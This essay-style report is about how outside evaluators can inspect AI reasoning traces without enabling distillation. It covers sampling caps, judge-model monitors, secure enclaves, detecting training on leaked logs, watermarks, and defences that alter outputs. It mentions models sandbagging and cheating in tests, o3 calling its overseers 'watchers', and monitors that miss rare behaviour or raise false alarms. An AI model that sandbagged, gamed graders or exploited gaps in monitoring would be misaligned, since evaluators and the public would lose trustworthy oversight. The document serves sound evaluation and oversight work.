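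Access terms can also cap the number of traces an evaluator reads. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of traces and the evaluator reads $n$ of them at random, the chance that none of those $n$ shows it is $(1-p)^n$.

| Traces read | Tokens | Chance of missing behaviour in 1% of traces | In 0.1% of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 million | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 6 million | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 36 million | close to 0 | 5% |

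Five hundred traces contain more text than s1 used for training, but they would probably not include a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. A cap on traces low enough to prevent any useful training is therefore too low for an evaluator to find rare behaviour, which is often what safety evaluators care about most.

A cap on the number of traces an evaluator can open works better if the evaluator first sees the model's actions in every run and then picks which traces to open. This helps the evaluator find cheating, which usually shows in the actions. It helps less with sandbagging, where a deliberate failure looks like an ordinary one. If the developer picks the traces, the evaluator can't treat them as a fair sample.

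Summaries serve neither evaluators nor developers well. Hartman and colleagues cite research showing that compressing a trace can introduce false details and obscure important steps, and a passing remark about a grader is the kind of detail a summary would drop. Copiers can also rebuild usable training text from summaries.

### Letting a model read the traces

A developer could instead have a judge model read every trace and give the evaluator only its answers to agreed questions, such as whether the trace mentions a grader. Ten yes-or-no questions about 20,000 traces produce 25 kilobytes of answers, far too little to reconstruct the reasoning. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a researcher proposes questions, the model's owner approves them, and the researcher learns only the answers.

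The evaluator then depends on the judge's accuracy. A GPT-5 monitor that METR used on 51 transcripts raised seven false alarms. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,700 of the 20,000 traces. The monitor had also missed about a fifth of METR's artificial examples. In addition, a judge can check only for what people think to look for. OpenAI's researchers learned that o3 used words like "watchers" for its overseers by reading large numbers of traces themselves.

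Evaluators need some way to check such results. UK AISI's open-source tool, Transect, helps them follow an agent's work and compare their interpretation with the transcript, but only if they can see the transcript.

A reasonable compromise is to use the judge but also let the evaluator read a small sample of traces. The evaluator might choose 100 traces that the judge flagged and 100 that it didn't, which would give a rough estimate of how often the judge is wrong. The sample would total 2.4 million tokens, half of what s1 used. Many developers could probably accept the risk of exposing that much, especially if the tasks cover subjects of little commercial interest.

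*Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, describes running custom queries on a private training dataset held by EleutherAI, an AI research group, without revealing the data. Evaluators could query training records in the same way, for example to find what share of RL attempts went to a grader that could read the trace. OpenAI reported 1.5% for one affected grader of GPT-5.4 Thinking. That figure is more useful for judging whether to trust the traces than thousands of the traces would be, and it reveals no reward code.

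### Deleting the logs

A contract can require the evaluator to delete the traces it collected after the test. This shortens the period in which someone could steal them, but the developer can't confirm that every copy is gone.

Deleting traces also prevents an evaluator from re-examining them later. When OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had accidentally read its models' traces, an evaluator that still had traces from those models could have checked whether they looked unusually clean. One solution is for a third party to keep an encrypted copy and open it only if both sides agree.

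Evaluators have their own reason to want the developer's logs deleted, because the logs contain their test questions. Anthropic required every user of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, partly to catch misuse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. The public therefore lost an independent score.

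### Secure enclaves

*Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs confidentiality on both sides, and that existing arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory with keys that even the machine's owner can't read.

The processor also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check the hash against the code they agreed on. If it matches, the developer sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in the test questions. The test runs only after both have approved it. The results go to whichever party they agreed on, and the enclave shuts down.

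The agreed code must not leak anything, which is a problem if the developer wants to hide part of it. The solution is to restrict the hidden part to an approved list of operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the confidential material. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time proposing, reviewing and approving the code.

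The first trial with real secrets came in August 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two outside bodies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

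*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in the guarantee. Gemini's software relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to remove, so AVERI knowingly accepted a set-up in which it could not inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, though much less than if it had sent its prompts through the ordinary API.

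The trial did not limit what AVERI could carry away, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's outputs. But Trask and colleagues describe a general design that sends the evaluator only aggregate results. A developer and an evaluator could also run the judge model inside the enclave, so that the traces never leave it and the developer never sees the questions. This looks like the most promising arrangement for large tests, though the evaluator would still need the right to open some traces, for the same reason as before.

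Scaling to larger models may be the harder problem. The encryption slows the hardware by less than 5%, but the trial used a single Nvidia chip and one of Google's smaller models. A model with trillions of parameters needs many connected chips, and the timing of the traffic between them could leak details of the model's design.

### Detecting later training on evaluation logs

The arrangements described so far are meant to keep text from leaving. A developer can also try to find out afterwards whether someone trained a model on it. The risk of being detected might deter an evaluator's staff, even if it doesn't deter anyone else.

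Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model $S$ with a reference model $R$, usually an earlier version from the same family. They take questions $x_i$, collect a possible teacher's text $y_i$ for each, and calculate

$$f_i = \ell_R(x_i, y_i) - \ell_S(x_i, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token. A positive score means that the suspect predicts the teacher's text better than its predecessor did. Without the reference, the comparison favours any teacher whose text is simply easy to predict.

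The researchers trained 24 students themselves and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. For all 19, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates. For seven public models known to have learned from R1, it picked R1 from ten candidates. In another test, 32 training examples were enough for the method to rank the right teacher first. Reasoning traces leave a much clearer mark on a student than answers do. When the researchers gave the method only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, its accuracy fell to zero.

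Naming the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether there was one. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates and set the threshold for naming a teacher using other teachers, the method wrongly named a substitute in 5 of 19 cases. They also assume that the suspect model had a single teacher, learned from it in the last stage of training, and reveals its token probabilities. A rival's model trained on several teachers and finished with RL would be a harder case.

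Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on DeepSeek's R1, and o1 ranked near the top of the candidates. This result adds little to the dispute over R1's training because the reference was a much smaller DeepSeek model, the web data used to train R1's base model included answers from OpenAI's models, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

Other groups also try to avoid false accusations. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some comparison models on the teacher's traces and others only on reference answers, to learn what score to expect from a model that didn't copy the teacher. Their test detected every copy at a 2% significance level, but they tried it with only one teacher and one kind of student. The method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) gives no attribution when the evidence doesn't point to a single teacher.

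For evaluation logs, the developer knows exactly which questions the evaluator asked. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a method for testing whether a particular question was in a model's distillation data. On a model trained on s1's dataset, the method flagged 47% of the training questions and wrongly flagged 1% of others. If those rates held for the large test, the method would flag about 940 of the 2,000 tasks for a model trained on the test's traces, compared with about 20 for a model that wasn't. That difference would be clear, but the questions might also have reached the model by another route.

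### Marks in the text

A developer can also put a watermark in the traces. A secret key coordinates the model's random choices between words in a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. A student model trained on the text picks up some of this pattern. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. A developer could give each evaluator a separate key to identify the source of a leak.

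The detector needs only text from the suspect model. It runs the text through a small, clean model and calculates how training on it would change that model's weights. It then removes the changes that unmarked text would also cause, and checks whether the remainder matches the secret key better than 999 decoy keys. With the threshold set for one false alarm in a thousand, the detector caught 79% of 1,200 student models when the watermark was the easiest form to detect and 45% when it was the hardest. An earlier detector caught 29% and 1.3%.

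The watermark's main weakness is dilution. Detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of a student's training traces carried the hardest form of the watermark, and passed 90% only when three quarters of them carried it. The 20,000 traces in the large test would make up about 2.5% of a dataset the size of DeepSeek's. So a watermark would probably detect copying by a small group that trained only on the evaluation logs, but miss it in a large company that added the logs to its own data.

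The watermark was still detectable after RL, but further fine-tuning on clean reasoning traces reduced detection to chance, even for the form that was easiest to detect. The developer also has to test the suspected model on the subject that the marked traces covered, because student models trained on marked mathematics traces showed almost no sign of the watermark when asked about code.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found a strong signal under easier conditions. After its student trained on 40,000 texts, all marked, the detector flagged about 80% of the student's writing, compared with just over 1% for students of an unmarked teacher.

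Marking does little harm to the test. In the schemes that Chang and colleagues mainly study, it leaves the teacher's word probabilities unchanged on average, so the evaluator is still measuring the same model.

### Altered outputs and valid tests

That isn't true of defences that make text worse for training. If a developer alters its model's outputs to hinder distillation, an evaluator who receives the altered outputs is testing a different model from the one other customers use. Evaluators are likely to trigger such a defence because their requests look much like a distiller's.

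Defences against distillation can greatly weaken the model they protect. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested several on an open 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the reasoning was the only one that clearly reduced what a student model learned, but it also cut the teacher's score on competition mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%. Limiting responses to 1,024 tokens reduced the teacher's mathematics performance by only 4%, but it hardly hindered the student.

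Some alterations wouldn't show in the scores. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* describes defended models that still give the right answer while their reasoning gets worse, which it calls "anti-distillation hacking". An evaluator reading those traces might conclude that the developer had rewarded answers without regard to readability, or that the model was hiding its reasoning, when the defence had caused the change.

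The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that even visible changes can complicate a test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), classifiers screened for several kinds of request, including those about cybersecurity or biology and attempts at distillation. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests and the user saw a notice. Through the API, flagged requests failed unless the customer had chosen to let Opus answer.

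Testers had to decide how to score blocked questions. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, reported that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond when Opus answered those questions, which put it in second place, and 55.6% when they counted as failures, which put it in 94th. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published a blended score that included Opus's answers on about 8% of the tasks. Readers could interpret these scores only because the testers knew which model had answered.

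Fable 5 also had the silent safeguard for which Anthropic apologised in June. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, an estimated 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that this safeguard was separate from the one for distillation, which Anthropic's launch announcement listed among the categories with a visible switch to Opus. Some accounts nonetheless describe the silent safeguard as a defence against distillation.

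When a defence alters responses silently, an evaluator can't calculate either of Vals AI's scores. Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks, and a hidden defence alters 30% of its responses and lowers its success rate on those to 40%. The evaluator measures 54% and can't tell the defended model from a slightly weaker one. If the defence affects some subjects more than others, the evaluator may also report a weakness that the model doesn't have.

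Developers can exempt evaluators from such defences. Anthropic already gives outside testers different versions of a model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. But an exempt evaluator receives the traces in the form most useful to someone copying the model, so the developer has to control how many leave the test, through an enclave, a judge model or a limit on inspection.

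The evaluator also has to know that the exemption is real. A written assurance is some evidence, but a signed fingerprint from an enclave would be stronger evidence, provided the evaluator can inspect the code behind it. In the Gemini trial, AVERI could inspect only part of the code.
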